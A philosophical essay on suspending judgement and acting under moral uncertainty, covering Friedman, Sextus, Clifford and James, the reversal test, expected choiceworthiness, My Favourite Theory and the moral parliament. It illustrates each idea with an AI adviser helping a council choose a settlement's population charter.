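If the council lacks the evidence to believe either answer, it could simply believe neither, so it needs a reason to take the further attitude of suspending judgement. Friedman (2017), in *Why Suspend Judging?*, argues that people suspend judgement in order to inquire. She claims that someone suspends judgement on a question if and only if they are inquiring into it. By inquiring she means having the question on one's agenda and being alert to information that bears on it, which doesn't require actively gathering evidence.

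She argues for the two halves separately. "I know who won the election, but I wonder who won" sounds terrible, and she thinks the best explanation is that wondering includes suspending judgement, which conflicts with knowing. For the other half, she asks what colour Thomas Jefferson's Ferrari was. Once people realize he didn't have one, it makes no sense to keep inquiring into its colour or to suspend judgement about it. This is what we would expect if suspending judgement is a way of inquiring.

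One objection is that people often suspend judgement after giving up. Friedman describes a detective who has followed every lead and thinks she will probably never learn how a thief escaped. The detective can still be curious, and Friedman thinks her curiosity is enough to keep the question open.

In *Being Neutral*, Matthew McGrath thinks Friedman treats three different states as one. The first is suspending judgement, which he takes to mean putting it off, as when someone waits for a test result before deciding whether spots on her skin are benign. The second is inquiring, and the third is the neutral opinion itself, which he calls agnosticism. People can have good reasons to put off judgement that don't depend on how strong their current evidence is. For example, someone comparing two insurance plans at midnight may wait because she knows she will think more clearly in the morning.

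McGrath also imagines someone who makes himself incurious until better evidence arrives, so that he won't be tempted to judge too soon. Friedman (2024), in *Suspension of judgment is a question-directed attitude*, replies that if a genie removed all his interest in the question, he would no longer be suspending judgement and would be back where he was before he heard of it. She also withdraws the conclusion she drew from the plumber case, because she now thinks a reader who has begun to wonder has already suspended judgement.

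Other philosophers have proposed further definitions. Masny (2020), in *Friedman on suspended judgment*, suggests that people who suspend judgement have no belief either way, believe that they have none, and intend to settle the matter. Flamini (2024) argues that what people call suspension is a mental act that someone can perform while believing an answer. Ferrari and Incurvati distinguish several agnostic stances. Some of this looks like the kind of verbal dispute Chalmers describes, since everyone involved could agree that people put off judgements, stay curious and hold neutral opinions, and disagree only about which of these to call suspension.

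The distinctions still matter for an AI adviser. If it tells the council "I don't know" and forgets the matter, it has not left the question open in Friedman's sense. Suppose a month later it reads a survey in which residents of a crowded settlement describe their lives as barely tolerable. An adviser that still had the charter question open would notice that the survey is relevant.

### Living without an answer

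The ancient Pyrrhonian sceptics tried to live while suspending judgement about nearly everything. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, probably written in the second or third century, Sextus Empiricus defines suspension as a state of the intellect in which one neither affirms nor denies anything. The sceptic is skilled at setting opposing arguments and appearances against each other until neither side seems more convincing. Suspension follows, and then, to the sceptic's surprise, peace of mind.

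Scholars disagree about whether this is sincere inquiry. Sextus says that sceptics are still searching for the truth, but also that they study nature in order to oppose every account with an equal one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) reports Myles Burnyeat's argument that sceptics can't be tranquil unless they are in some sense satisfied that no answers are coming, which is hard to reconcile with continuing to search.

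The more famous objection is that a sceptic cannot act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* gives the example of leaving a room without hitting a wall, which seems to require a belief about where the wall is. David Hume thought that if everyone followed Pyrrhonian principles, people would sink into lethargy and die. Grgić (2016), in *Apraxia, Appearances, and Beliefs*, states the objection as a dilemma in which sceptics must either do nothing or abandon their scepticism.

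Sextus replies that sceptics can act on how things appear. Honey appears sweet to him, and he grants that. He suspends judgement only about whether it really is sweet, and he doesn't need to settle that before eating it. He says that ordinary life has four guides:

- nature, which makes people able to perceive and think;
- feelings, as when hunger drives people to food;
- the laws and customs of their country;
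- the skills they have learned, such as a craft.

Sceptics follow all four without any theory about why they are right. Vogt argues that when Sextus speaks of sceptics giving assent, he means a kind of assent involved in acting, not in forming beliefs. If so, Sextus can answer the dilemma, at least for everyday life, since a sceptical carpenter, for example, can build a good table while suspending judgement on whether tables exist.

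An AI could use similar guides. Suppose a cricket farmer asks it for help with a production schedule, and the AI has no settled view on whether insects suffer. Without resolving that question, it can follow food safety law and good trade practice, answer accurately, and recommend the quicker of two equally cheap killing methods.

Customs are often less neutral than they seem. People farm crickets by the million partly because they assume that crickets don't matter much. Sextus accepted by custom that piety is good, and in a slave-owning society the same reasoning would have led him to go along with slavery. There is also no custom to follow in new situations, such as founding a settlement whose charter nobody can amend.

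Wei Dai's advice to designers of AI safety schemes would make a better test. He suggests that they avoid relying on controversial philosophical ideas and, in areas like metaethics, explain why the result would be good, or at least acceptable, under each plausible position that people now hold. An AI could similarly check whether a norm would be acceptable under each plausible answer to the open question. "Give the council accurate forecasts, and tell it which moral assumption the recommendation depends on" is acceptable on every view in population ethics, while "Recommend whatever produces the most wellbeing" is acceptable on some but not on all of them. In some decisions no available norm will pass, and the AI then has to act on a more controversial one or not act.

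### Clifford against James

The mathematician W. K. Clifford wrote the classic defence of suspending judgement, *The Ethics of Belief* (1877). A shipowner suspects that his old ship is unsafe, talks himself into trusting it, and collects the insurance when it sinks with its passengers. Clifford thinks the man would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had. The general argument runs roughly as follows:

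1. Every belief can influence what a person does, if only by making similar beliefs easier to accept.
2. People pass on their beliefs and habits of thought, so no belief is a purely private matter.
3. Believing without enough evidence weakens the habit of testing things, even when the belief is true or harmless.
4. Therefore it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence.

William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896):

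1. People have two intellectual aims, to believe truths and to avoid errors. Someone who believed nothing would achieve the second perfectly and fail completely at the first.
2. Evidence can't tell people how to weigh one aim against the other. Their temperament does that, and Clifford's rule expresses a strong fear of being wrong.
3. When an option is genuine and evidence can't decide it, people who leave the question open also risk losing the truth.
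4. Therefore they may let their hopes and temperament decide such a question.

James calls an option genuine when it is living, forced and momentous. It is living if the person finds both answers at least somewhat believable. It is forced if the person cannot avoid choosing. The choice between going out with an umbrella and going out without one is not forced, because the person can stay at home, but everyone must either accept a claim or go without it. An option is momentous if the chance is unique, the stakes are high and the decision is irreversible, as with James's example of an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. If any of these three conditions is missing, the option is trivial. James thought few scientific questions were genuine options, so he agreed with Clifford that scientists should usually wait.

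James can accept Clifford's first three premises, including that careless belief does these harms, and still say that Clifford left out the harms of not believing. James also gave cases in which belief helps to make itself true. If someone won't believe that a new acquaintance likes him until he has proof, the two will probably never become friends.

The council's option is living, because its members find both charters defensible, and it is momentous. It isn't forced while the council can adopt a provisional charter. If the settlement's backers will withdraw unless the council adopts a permanent charter by June, the council is forced to adopt one, but it doesn't have to believe that the charter it adopts is better. Clifford allowed for this when he wrote that people often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief, partly because acting is how they get more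 evidence.

James would have resisted this separation of belief from action, since he measured belief by willingness to act irrevocably. That measure seems wrong, because a patient can agree to an irreversible operation that she thinks has a 60% chance of working without believing that it will work. His friendship cases don't apply here either, because the council can't make the total view true by being confident in it, unless Gloor is right and this is a question that people settle by choosing an answer. So an AI adviser facing the June deadline can recommend a charter while saying that it has no settled view on which is better.

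### When the settlement grows in the meantime

Selim Berker has written that action has no equivalent of suspending judgement. A person can avoid both believing and disbelieving that Charter A is better, but either adopts it or doesn't. Meylan, in *What do we do when we suspend judgement*, answers that people can refrain in both cases, if suspending judgement is itself a mental action. Meylan may be right that refraining is something people do, but a council that refrains from adopting a charter still leaves the settlement in some condition, and residents continue to have children there.

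Suppose the settlement has 10,000 people, Charter B would cap it at 20,000, and the council refuses to choose. If the population grows by 5% a year, it will pass the cap in the fifteenth year. After that the council can adopt Charter B only by sending people away, so it will have chosen something close to Charter A without a vote. It could instead stop all growth while it thinks, but that would keep the settlement small, as supporters of Charter B want. Many of the people who would have lived under Charter A would then never exist.

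A third possibility is to slow growth to 2% a year, which would put off the cap for 35 years. This keeps both charters available for longer, though supporters of either could complain in the meantime. An adviser that says only "the question is open, so do nothing yet" leaves out what the council most needs. It should say which interim rule it recommends, which charter that rule favours, and when each charter will stop being available.

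### Too much suspension

People can also suspend judgement when they shouldn't. One form of this is false balance, or presenting two sides as about equally well supported when they aren't. An AI that offered balanced arguments on whether slavery is wrong would be treating a closed question as open. This is a mistake on Friedman's account, which proposes a norm that people who know the answer to a question ought not to inquire into it. She allows that double-checking may be fine in other respects, but someone who checks the same thing forever has gone wrong.

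Sextus's method is to find an equally convincing argument on the other side. This is dangerous here because a clever enough arguer may be able to do that for almost any claim. If an AI can write persuasive essays both for and against slavery, that shows it writes well but is very little evidence about whether slavery is wrong.

Sextus also gives a reason to withhold assent from an argument he can't refute. Before the founder of a school was born, he says, the argument for the school's doctrine was already sound, though nobody could see it yet. In the same way, a sound opposing argument may exist now that nobody has found. This is a good reason for humility, but it applies equally to every argument, so it can't help anyone tell an open question from a settled one.

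An AI can avoid much false balance by separating a verdict from its explanation. Philosophers disagree about why slavery is wrong. Some point to the suffering it causes, others to the rights it violates, and others to the fact that nobody could reasonably agree to it. An AI can be certain that slavery is wrong while suspending judgement on why. The charter question differs because people who have thought carefully about it disagree about the verdict itself.

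People can also use doubt as an excuse. McGrath gives the example of a politician who suspends judgement on climate change, perhaps without realizing why, to avoid feeling pressure to act against the wishes of donors. McGrath thinks people can be blameworthy for this, since putting off a judgement is something they do. Like the belief of Clifford's shipowner, the politician's doubt is convenient. One check is to ask whether the doubter demands as much evidence when the answer would be convenient. If a council member wants another ten years of philosophy before limiting immigration, but would expand the port tomorrow on a consultant's forecast, her doubts probably don't come from a lack of evidence.

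### The reversal test

Too much suspension of judgement usually favours the status quo. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord devised a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006), which is mainly about whether people should use technology to increase human intelligence. If someone thinks that raising some quantity would be bad and that lowering it would also be bad, they should explain why the present level is the best one, or at least why no small change in either direction would improve it. If they can't, we have reason to suspect that they prefer the present level only because it is the present level.

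There can be good explanations, such as that people have adapted to the current level or that the change itself may be costly or risky. Bostrom and Ord add a second test for people who appeal to these. Suppose pollution is about to lower everyone's intelligence and a treatment would cancel out the effect. Most people would want the treatment. Years later the pollution clears up, and treated people are about to become more intelligent than anyone was before. Someone who thinks they shouldn't undo the treatment seems to accept the higher level after all, and this time keeping it doesn't require another intervention.

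Suppose the settlement has grown to 12,000 people, and the AI adviser recommends holding the population there because population ethics is unresolved. The council should ask what the adviser would say about reducing it to 11,000. If the adviser opposes that for the same reason, it needs to explain what is special about 12,000. Perhaps the water system serves exactly that many, or a reduction would force families to leave their homes. Otherwise, 12,000 is just the population when the council happened to ask, and the adviser would have used the same argument to defend a different number three years later.

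For the second test, suppose an epidemic threatens to reduce the population, and the council admits extra families to make up the loss. The epidemic then ends early, leaving the settlement on course for 13,000. If the adviser wouldn't send the extra families away, it may not really object to a settlement of 13,000. But sending them away would break promises to them, and never inviting them would not, so the test is less decisive here than in the case of intelligence.

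The reversal test doesn't rule out waiting. The council may have good reason to stay at 12,000 if it can move from there to either charter but can't easily move back from 20,000. That reason depends on which positions the council can later change. If the settlement had started at 20,000, the same reason might support whatever changes would make Charter B possible again.

### Who decides that a question is open?

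An AI that treats open questions differently from settled ones has to sort them, and sorting them is itself a philosophical task. Someone who thinks the total view is obviously correct will say the charter question is settled. The AI could suspend judgement on whether the charter question is open, but then it would need to know whether this second question is open, and so on.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Greek Skepticism* describes a related objection from ancient critics, that someone who claims people should suspend judgement about everything has made a judgement. Sextus answered that sceptical slogans apply to themselves, and that he uses them only to report how things seem to him. An AI could likewise say, "This question looks open to me, and I may be wrong about that." The statement is consistent, but the council would still have to guess how much weight to give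 it.

People can suspend judgement despite the regress. If Friedman is right, suspending judgement is an attitude much like curiosity, so people can be undecided without first proving that they ought to be, just as they can be curious about a question without first establishing that it deserves their curiosity. The regress is a problem for policies, such as when developers tell an AI to handle open questions with special care. The AI must first sort open questions from settled ones, and its sorting mistakes will lead to mistakes in how it handles them.

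One reply is to use a fixed stopping rule. For example, an AI might treat a moral question as settled only if 90% of the people who have studied it agree. The AI could apply this rule without doing any philosophy, but somebody had to do philosophy to choose the 90% and decide whose agreement counts. In many past societies, an AI following this rule would have treated the permissibility of slavery as settled. Another rule would let the AI ask whether a question is open but never whether that judgement is itself open. This ends the regress, but any error in the first judgement goes uncorrected. The main advantage of fixed rules is that people can read, debate and revise them, whereas a model's case-by-case judgements are much harder to inspect.

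A more promising reply is to let the threshold depend on what is at stake. Let *p* be the AI's credence in an answer, *L* the loss from acting on it if it is wrong, and *W* the cost of waiting. Ignoring anything the council might learn while it waits, acting is better when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *W*, or equivalently when

*p* > 1 − *W*/*L*.

If waiting does 1 unit of harm and a mistake does only 10, because the council could amend the charter later, the AI needs to be 90% sure before it acts. If the mistake is permanent and does 1,000 units of harm, it needs to be 99.9% sure. In both cases, the AI can decide whether to act without giving a yes-or-no verdict on whether the question is open.

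The size of *L* depends on the answer to the disputed question. Someone who accepts the total view will think that wrongly choosing Charter B wastes an enormous amount of wellbeing, while someone who accepts the average view will think it loses nothing. The AI can't assign *L* a value without some view about population ethics, or about how to combine several views.

Reversibility is easier to judge. The council's lawyers can say whether anyone will be able to amend the charter, and an engineer can say whether a reservoir can be drained, even if they have never thought about population ethics. A reasonable rule would therefore rely mostly on reversibility. When people can easily undo a decision, the AI can use its ordinary judgement and not worry much about whether the question is open. When they can't, it should treat any seriously disputed answer as open, even one it feels sure of.

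This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Sometimes waiting is irreversible too, as it would be if the population passed 20,000 while the council was still deciding. Someone then has to make a philosophical judgement under pressure, and no rule guarantees that it will be right.

### Doubt that shows in conduct

Dai, writing from outside the profession, has complained that philosophers underestimate how difficult philosophy is. In his view, they propose new solutions to ancient problems with great confidence, seldom make a sustained attack on their own ideas, and rarely argue that uncertainty is the right attitude to a topic, except sometimes in ethics. He adds that few seem worried that philosophical difficulty could make AI dangerous.

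Two academic philosophers disagreed with him. One said that most of the profession takes the difficulty seriously, and that the confident tone of papers is a convention that doesn't reflect what their authors think. Dai responded by asking about philosophers' conduct: whether the two knew of any who had moved into metaphilosophy because their own problems seemed too hard, whether any had called for a pause in AI development to allow more time for philosophy, and how often philosophers said that, on reflection, their own solution had many problems.

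The answers were mixed. Some people take up metaethics because they are frustrated with ethics, and many grow more interested in the methods of their own field as they gain experience. The first philosopher said that many colleagues working on AI safety would love a pause, but that calling for one seemed useless because it wouldn't happen, and would use up limited attention and credibility. Dai replied that a blog post takes little effort, and that if everyone who privately wants a pause stays silent, nobody will learn how many there are.

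They also disagreed about how often philosophers change their minds. The first philosopher thought that few of his friends had firmly abandoned a research project as mistaken, though he himself had left one area after becoming pessimistic about it. The second said that philosophers often give up on projects, but outsiders don't see it because nobody wants to publish a paper that only retracts an earlier one. Hilary Putnam was famous for changing his mind, and Wesley Salmon gave up an influential theory of causal explanation because of counterexamples from Philip Kitcher.

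Silence about a pause is one of Dai's weaker signs, because someone can think philosophy is extremely hard and still judge that calling for a pause is a waste of effort. How heavily people rely on their own answers is a better sign. Dai has elsewhere compared homemade theories of metaethics to homemade cryptography. He is happy for people to invent them, but not to build highly consequential systems on them before others have reviewed them extensively and agreed that they work.

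The same signs would be useful for judging an AI, because a modest tone is easy to produce and a model that hedges on everything will have one. The council could ask its adviser for the best objection to the adviser's own recommendation, and see whether a good objection ever changes what it recommends.

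## Keeping moral uncertainty explicit

An adviser that is unsure which charter is better may still have to recommend one by June. It could reason from the moral theory it finds most plausible as if that theory were certain, or it could let every view it takes seriously affect the recommendation and show the council how much each one did.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that people should be uncertain about most contested moral questions, because ethics is difficult and people who have thought about it equally hard reach different views. People are also generally overconfident. In psychological research the book cites, people who claim to be 98% certain of something are wrong about 30% of the time. Nobody can check moral beliefs this way, but it would be odd if ethics were the one subject on which people were well calibrated.

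### Expected choiceworthiness

Choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral view favours an option. Let *C*(*Tᵢ*) be the adviser's credence in theory *Tᵢ*, and *CWᵢ*(*x*) the choiceworthiness of option *x* on that theory. The expected choiceworthiness of *x* is

EC(*x*) = Σ *C*(*Tᵢ*) × *CWᵢ*(*x*),

where the sum runs over all the theories. The default rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend is to choose the option with the highest total.

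Suppose the adviser has a credence of 0.6 in the total view and 0.4 in the average view, and scores the two permanent charters like this:

| | Credence | Charter A | Charter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 0.6 | 100 | 40 |
| Average view | 0.4 | 10 | 90 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 64 | 60 |

Charter A scores 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 10 = 64, and Charter B scores 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60. Charter A is ahead by 60 points on the total view and behind by 80 on the average view. If *p* is the credence in the total view, A wins when 60*p* > 80(1 − *p*), which requires *p* to be above 4/7, or about 0.57.

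The rule can recommend an option that is wrong on every view. MacAskill and colleagues describe a doctor, Susan, who has one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman called Anne and a chimpanzee called Charlotte. The whole vial would give Anne a welfare of 50 or Charlotte a welfare of 100, and splitting it would give each of them 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare counts fully and that it counts for nothing. Giving everything to Anne scores 50 either way, giving everything to Charlotte scores 100 or 0, and splitting the vial scores 98 or 49. Splitting has the highest expected score, 73.5 compared with 50 for each alternative, so the rule recommends it. Susan knows that splitting is slightly wrong, but either alternative has an even chance of being gravely wrong.

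People already average in this way when they are unsure of the facts, and there are two reasons to treat moral doubts the same way. First, it makes sense to assign probabilities even to necessary truths, which moral truths would be, if there are any. The thousandth digit of π is a matter of necessity, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if it is a 7. Second, people can't always tell which kind of doubt they have. Someone who wonders whether a chicken is a person, in the sense that matters morally, may not know whether she is unsure about chickens or about what counts as a person. It would be strange if she had to find out before deciding whether to eat one.

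### What the council loses with a bare verdict

If the adviser says only "Adopt Charter A", the council can't tell that the margin was 4 points, because a recommendation that rested on a credence of 0.99 would read the same. A member whose own credence in the total view is 0.55 would not know that the same reasoning leads her to Charter B, by 62.5 to 59.5. The council also wouldn't learn that Charter A is close to a disaster on the average view, which matters a lot if nobody can amend it.

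A useful record would contain:

- the moral views the adviser considered, and any serious ones it left out, such as views that set a threshold for how good a life must be;
- its credence in each view and where that credence came from, which for an AI includes its training and whatever its developers told it about ethics;
- the score of each option on each view, and how the adviser put the scores on a common scale;
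- the rule it used to combine them, and what other reasonable rules would recommend;
- the credences or scores at which the recommendation would change;
- whether it thinks the disputed question has a correct answer.

The numbers will look more exact than they are. MacAskill and colleagues don't assume that anyone has precise credences in moral theories. If an adviser can only place its credence in the total view between 0.5 and 0.7, it should report that range. Because that range includes 0.57, the council would then know that the adviser's moral views don't settle the matter.

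### My Favourite Theory

Many people handle moral uncertainty by picking one theory, such as utilitarianism or Kantianism, and trying to act on it. The rule called My Favourite Theory formalizes this approach. It permits an option if and only if the theory the person considers most likely to be true permits it. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended a version of it, with extra clauses for ties, in *In Defence of My Favourite Theory* (2014).

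The rule is simple and needs no scores. Anyone following it would choose Charter A whether their credence in the total view was 0.6 or 0.51, however terrible Charter A might be on the average view. Susan would never split the vial if she followed this rule.

The recommendation also depends on how one counts theories. Suppose the adviser realizes that its 0.6 covers two versions of the total view, which differ only about some animals that live far from the settlement, and gives each version 0.3. The average view, at 0.4, is now its favourite, so the recommendation switches to Charter B even though nothing relevant to the charters has changed.

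Gustafsson and Torpman propose treating two theories as one if the person is certain never to face a choice on which they differ. MacAskill and colleagues reply with the example of someone who is 98% confident that benefits to the worse off matter more, but divides that confidence among 98 versions that disagree slightly about how much more. She puts the remaining 2% in utilitarianism. Because she has less confidence in each of the 98 versions, utilitarianism becomes her favourite theory, and she has to follow it even when all the others agree that she should do something else.

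Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, answers that anyone who finds this absurd must think the 98 versions belong together. If there is a principled way to group them, My Favourite Theory can use it. Otherwise the critic is relying on the idea that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, which has its own problems. This seems a fair reply, though an adviser can't count theories until somebody finds the principle. Gustafsson now rejects My Favourite Theory for a different reason.

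### Putting two views on one scale

The calculation that gave 64 and 60 assumed that a point on the total view is worth the same as a point on the average view. But a theory by itself usually fixes only the ratios between differences in choiceworthiness. Its scores are on an interval scale, like temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, so one can multiply them all by a positive number *k* and add a constant without changing anything the theory implies. Adding a constant doesn't affect the comparison between charters, because it changes both scores by the same amount, but multiplying can change which charter wins. If the adviser multiplies the average view's scores by *k*, Charter A gets 60 + 4*k* and Charter B gets 24 + 36*k*, so Charter B wins when *k* is above 1.125.

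Suppose Charter A would support 100,000 people at a wellbeing of 2 each, and Charter B 20,000 people at 8. Charter A is ahead by 40,000 units of total wellbeing, and Charter B by 6 units of average wellbeing. If the adviser counts these units equally, as might seem natural, the average view affects the choice only if the adviser's credence in it is above 99.98%. Gustafsson notes that this exchange rate is implausible for that reason, and thinks that any other rate looks arbitrary.

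One could instead look for a case where the stakes seem equal on both views. Giving everyone in a settlement of fixed size one more unit of wellbeing is an improvement on either view, so perhaps it should count the same on both. If the settlement has 10,000 people, one unit of average wellbeing is then worth 10,000 units of total wellbeing, and the two charters tie, at 0.6 × 40,000 = 24,000 against 0.4 × 60,000 = 24,000. Charter B wins if the reference settlement has 12,000 people, and Charter A wins if it has 8,000. The method therefore gives a definite answer only after someone chooses the size of the reference settlement, which neither view determines.

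Susan's two views are easier to compare because they agree about how much Anne's welfare matters and differ only about Charlotte's, so Anne's welfare gives them a common unit. MacAskill and colleagues think comparisons are often meaningful, and that when they aren't, one can rescale the theories' scores to have equal variance. For theories that only rank options, they adapt the Borda rule from voting. Under each theory, an option gains a point for every option it beats and loses one for every option that beats it. They then weight the points by the credence in each theory.

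With just two options, equalizing the variance removes all information about stakes. Each view then scores one option above the other by the same amount, so the recommendation depends only on the credences. The adviser would recommend Charter A whenever its credence in the total view was above 0.5.

Gustafsson argues that every rule without comparisons between theories runs into trouble over time. Suppose someone has equal credence in two theories and knows that a forthcoming paper will raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, though she can't tell which. She will then choose between a bold option, worth 5 on the theory that gained support and 1 on the other, and a safe option, worth 4 on both. Under My Favourite Theory, she should choose the bold option whichever theory gains support.

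If the first theory is true, then by her own credences there is a 0.6 chance that the paper will support it, so the bold policy is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on that theory, while always playing safe is worth 4. The calculation is the same for the second theory. Her policy is therefore worse than playing safe on each theory's own scale, and this holds without any comparison between the scales. The same happens if she does whatever is most likely to be right, follows the Borda rule, or equalizes the variance of the options in front of her. She could resolve in advance to play safe, but after reading the paper she would have to act as if she hadn't read it.

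The adviser must therefore choose between exchange rates it can't fully justify and rules that can make things worse on every view. It should probably use an exchange rate and show which conclusions depend on it. For example, it could recommend Charter A unless a point on the average view is worth more than 1.125 points on the total view. This recommendation is clumsy, but the council can debate it.

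### The moral parliament

Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, and to do what the parliament would decide. Bostrom (2009) suggested this approach, which he had been working on with Toby Ord, but called it a kind of metaphor that he didn't think was exactly correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops it.

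In a parliament of 100, the total view has 60 delegates and the average view has 40. If they vote by simple majority, the 60 win every time and the other 40 have no influence. Newberry and Ord favour a version based on proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Charter A would then win with probability 0.6, and the minority would have some bargaining power.

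Suppose the planners draw up a Charter C for a settlement of intermediate size, which scores 80 on the total view and 75 on the average view. If the delegates can't agree and vote for their favourites, the outcome is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76 on the total view and 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 90 = 42 on the average view. Charter C scores higher on both views, so all 100 delegates have a reason to vote for it. Each delegate compares scores only within one theory, so they don't need an exchange rate between the two.

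| Rule | A or B, credence 0.6 in the total view | A or B, credence 0.55 | A, B or C, credence 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected choiceworthiness | A | B | C |
| My Favourite Theory | A | A | A |
| Borda rule | A | A | A |
| Equal variance | A | A | C |
| Parliament with proportional chances | A with probability 0.6 | A with probability 0.55 | C |

The Borda rule does not select Charter C because it uses only rankings, so it treats a close second place like a distant one. My Favourite Theory also does not select it, because the average view has no influence under that method.

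The parliament does well here because the example specifies who bargains over what. In general, someone has to decide which options the delegates may consider, what happens if talks fail, and whether a delegate may bluff. A delegate for a view that absolutely forbids some act may have nothing to trade. The original proposal leaves too much open to predict how the parliament would behave, so *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses the mathematical theory of bargaining to make the idea more precise. An AI that reports "my moral parliament chose C" should therefore also report the rules the parliament used.

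### Views with enormous stakes

Under expected choiceworthiness, a view with a small credence can decide the outcome if its stakes are high enough. Suppose the adviser gives 1% to a third view and scales the other two down to make room. Charter A's lead shrinks from 4 points to 3.96, and Charter B wins if the third view favours it by more than 396 points. If the third view's credence were one in a million, the threshold would be about four million points. Nothing in the formula rules out stakes that large, and someone who wanted to steer the council could invent a view that has them.

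Brian Weatherson has compared arguments like this to Pascal's wager. He is deeply sceptical of anyone who says that people who admit some chance that a view is right must act as if it is. MacAskill and colleagues are suspicious too, but they blame careless use of the rule. Their example is Peter Singer's argument that failing to give a large share of one's income to people in extreme poverty is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Someone who rejects this argument should still have some credence in the view that she has more reason to spend the money on herself, so she isn't bound to give just because giving is permissible whether or not Singer is right.

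The result then depends on the size of the stakes, which they estimate roughly. The figures they use put the cost of saving a child's life at about $3,200. They think it would clearly be wrong to refuse to spend that much to prevent a one-in-ten chance of a child drowning, but are far less sure about a one-in-a-hundred chance. So the stakes are at least ten times as large if Singer is right as if he is wrong, but perhaps less than a hundred times as large. Someone with a credence of 10% in his conclusion ought to give, while someone with a credence below 1% may keep the money.

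This works because people have intuitions about drowning children. It doesn't help with a view that assigns infinite value to some outcome, since any credence above zero then makes the expected value infinite too. The adviser could ignore every view below some cut-off, such as 1%, but the cut-off would be arbitrary, and a 2% view would be excluded if it were split into three equally likely versions. The adviser could instead equalize the views' variance over the available options, but a view on which the choice hardly matters would then count as much as one on which it matters enormously. Perhaps the best it can do is calculate the recommendation with and without the extreme view, and tell the council if a view with a credence of one in a thousand determines what it recommends for the settlement's future.

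### Uncertainty about the rule

At a credence of 0.55, expected choiceworthiness recommends Charter B and My Favourite Theory recommends Charter A. An adviser unsure which rule is right could assign credences to the rules, but it would then need a rule for combining those credences, and it might be unsure about that rule too. The adviser faced the same problem when it had to sort open questions from settled ones.

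MacAskill and colleagues answer that a person can be uncertain at any given level but not at all of them at once, because people have limited minds and soon run out of levels they can understand. She can therefore go up until she reaches a level at which she has no doubts, and follow the theory she finds there. They admit that this doesn't help someone who is uncertain at every level she can reach, but they point out that nobody can avoid relying on some rule she might doubt. Even "deal with moral uncertainty however you see fit" is such a rule.

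An AI might work through more levels of doubt than a person can, but its doubts may not run out. It still has to stop somewhere, and often it can stop early. For example, with two charters and a credence of 0.6, expected choiceworthiness, My Favourite Theory, the Borda rule and equal variance all favour A, so it makes no practical difference which rule is right. When the rules disagree, as they do at 0.55, the adviser can tell the council which rule it used and which others would have changed the answer.

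### Whether moral uncertainty matters at all

Weatherson, in *Running Risks Morally* (2014), and Elizabeth Harman, in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), think this approach starts from a mistake. In their view, what people ought to do depends on which moral view is true, not on their credences in moral views. If the total view is true, the council ought to adopt Charter A, even if every member is 99% sure of the average view.

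Weatherson argues that someone who hedges between moral theories has the wrong motive. A good person cares about the needy and about keeping promises, whereas the hedger cares about being in the right, which looks like a fetish. Harman argues that someone who does wrong because she believes the act is required is still to blame, since anyone who believes this doesn't care enough about whatever makes the act wrong.

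MacAskill and colleagues reply to Weatherson that a good person can care about both. If she came to believe that something she does every day is wrong and wasn't moved at all, that would be a defect in her. They also note that Weatherson allows people to avoid an act because it might be cowardly, and weighing that risk already takes moral uncertainty into account. Against Harman, they distinguish someone who is certain of a terrible view from someone like Susan, who has examined the facts and arguments as well as she can. It seems harsh to say that Susan doesn't care enough.

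An example supports taking moral uncertainty into account. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks animal welfare probably doesn't matter, but she isn't sure. The risotto is better if animal welfare matters and no worse if it doesn't, so ordering the foie gras seems to be some kind of mistake, even if animal welfare in fact doesn't matter.

In another case, Susan could pay $5 for a letter from her future self explaining what she will conclude about chimpanzees after long reflection. On each of her two views, she would do slightly better to save the $5 and give the whole vial to the right patient immediately. Yet she obviously ought to buy the letter, which is hard to explain if only the true view matters.

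Weatherson and Harman could answer that "ought" has two senses here and that only the one they use is moral. MacAskill and colleagues agree that there are two senses, because Susan can conclude that she ought to split the vial without lowering her credence in either of the views on which splitting is wrong. They call such options "appropriate" instead of right, but leave open whether the standard for appropriateness belongs to morality or to rationality.

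If that is all that remains, the dispute may be partly verbal, and it matters less to an adviser than it first appears. "Do what the true view recommends" doesn't help an adviser that doesn't know which view is true. A council that agreed with Weatherson would still want to see the scores on each view, because it would have to work out which view to follow.

### Ignorance and indeterminacy

Having a credence of 0.6 in the total view seems to mean being 60% confident that it is true. Moral anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what anyone values, so they need another account of what the credence is about. Lukas Gloor gives one in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*. He thinks people can be right or wrong about their idealized values, which are what they would value if they were perfectly wise and informed.

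Gloor describes one procedure that might reveal these values. A person has unlimited time in a pleasant place and an AI assistant that knows every school of philosophy. She can talk to simulated philosophers, or have copies of herself live other lives and report back. Eventually she specifies what she values. On this account, if she has a credence of 0.6 in the total view, she thinks there is a 60% chance that she would endorse it at the end of this procedure.

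But she might not arrive at the same values every time. The result could depend on the order in which she met the arguments, the people around her, or how her assistant phrased things. If small changes like these led her to adopt different values, each time with confidence, then her idealized values are what Gloor calls under-defined. He compares this to wanting to be athletically fit and then learning that marathon runners and sprinters have different bodies. Nobody can discover which of them is really fit. One person may choose the marathon and train for it wholeheartedly, and another may not care.

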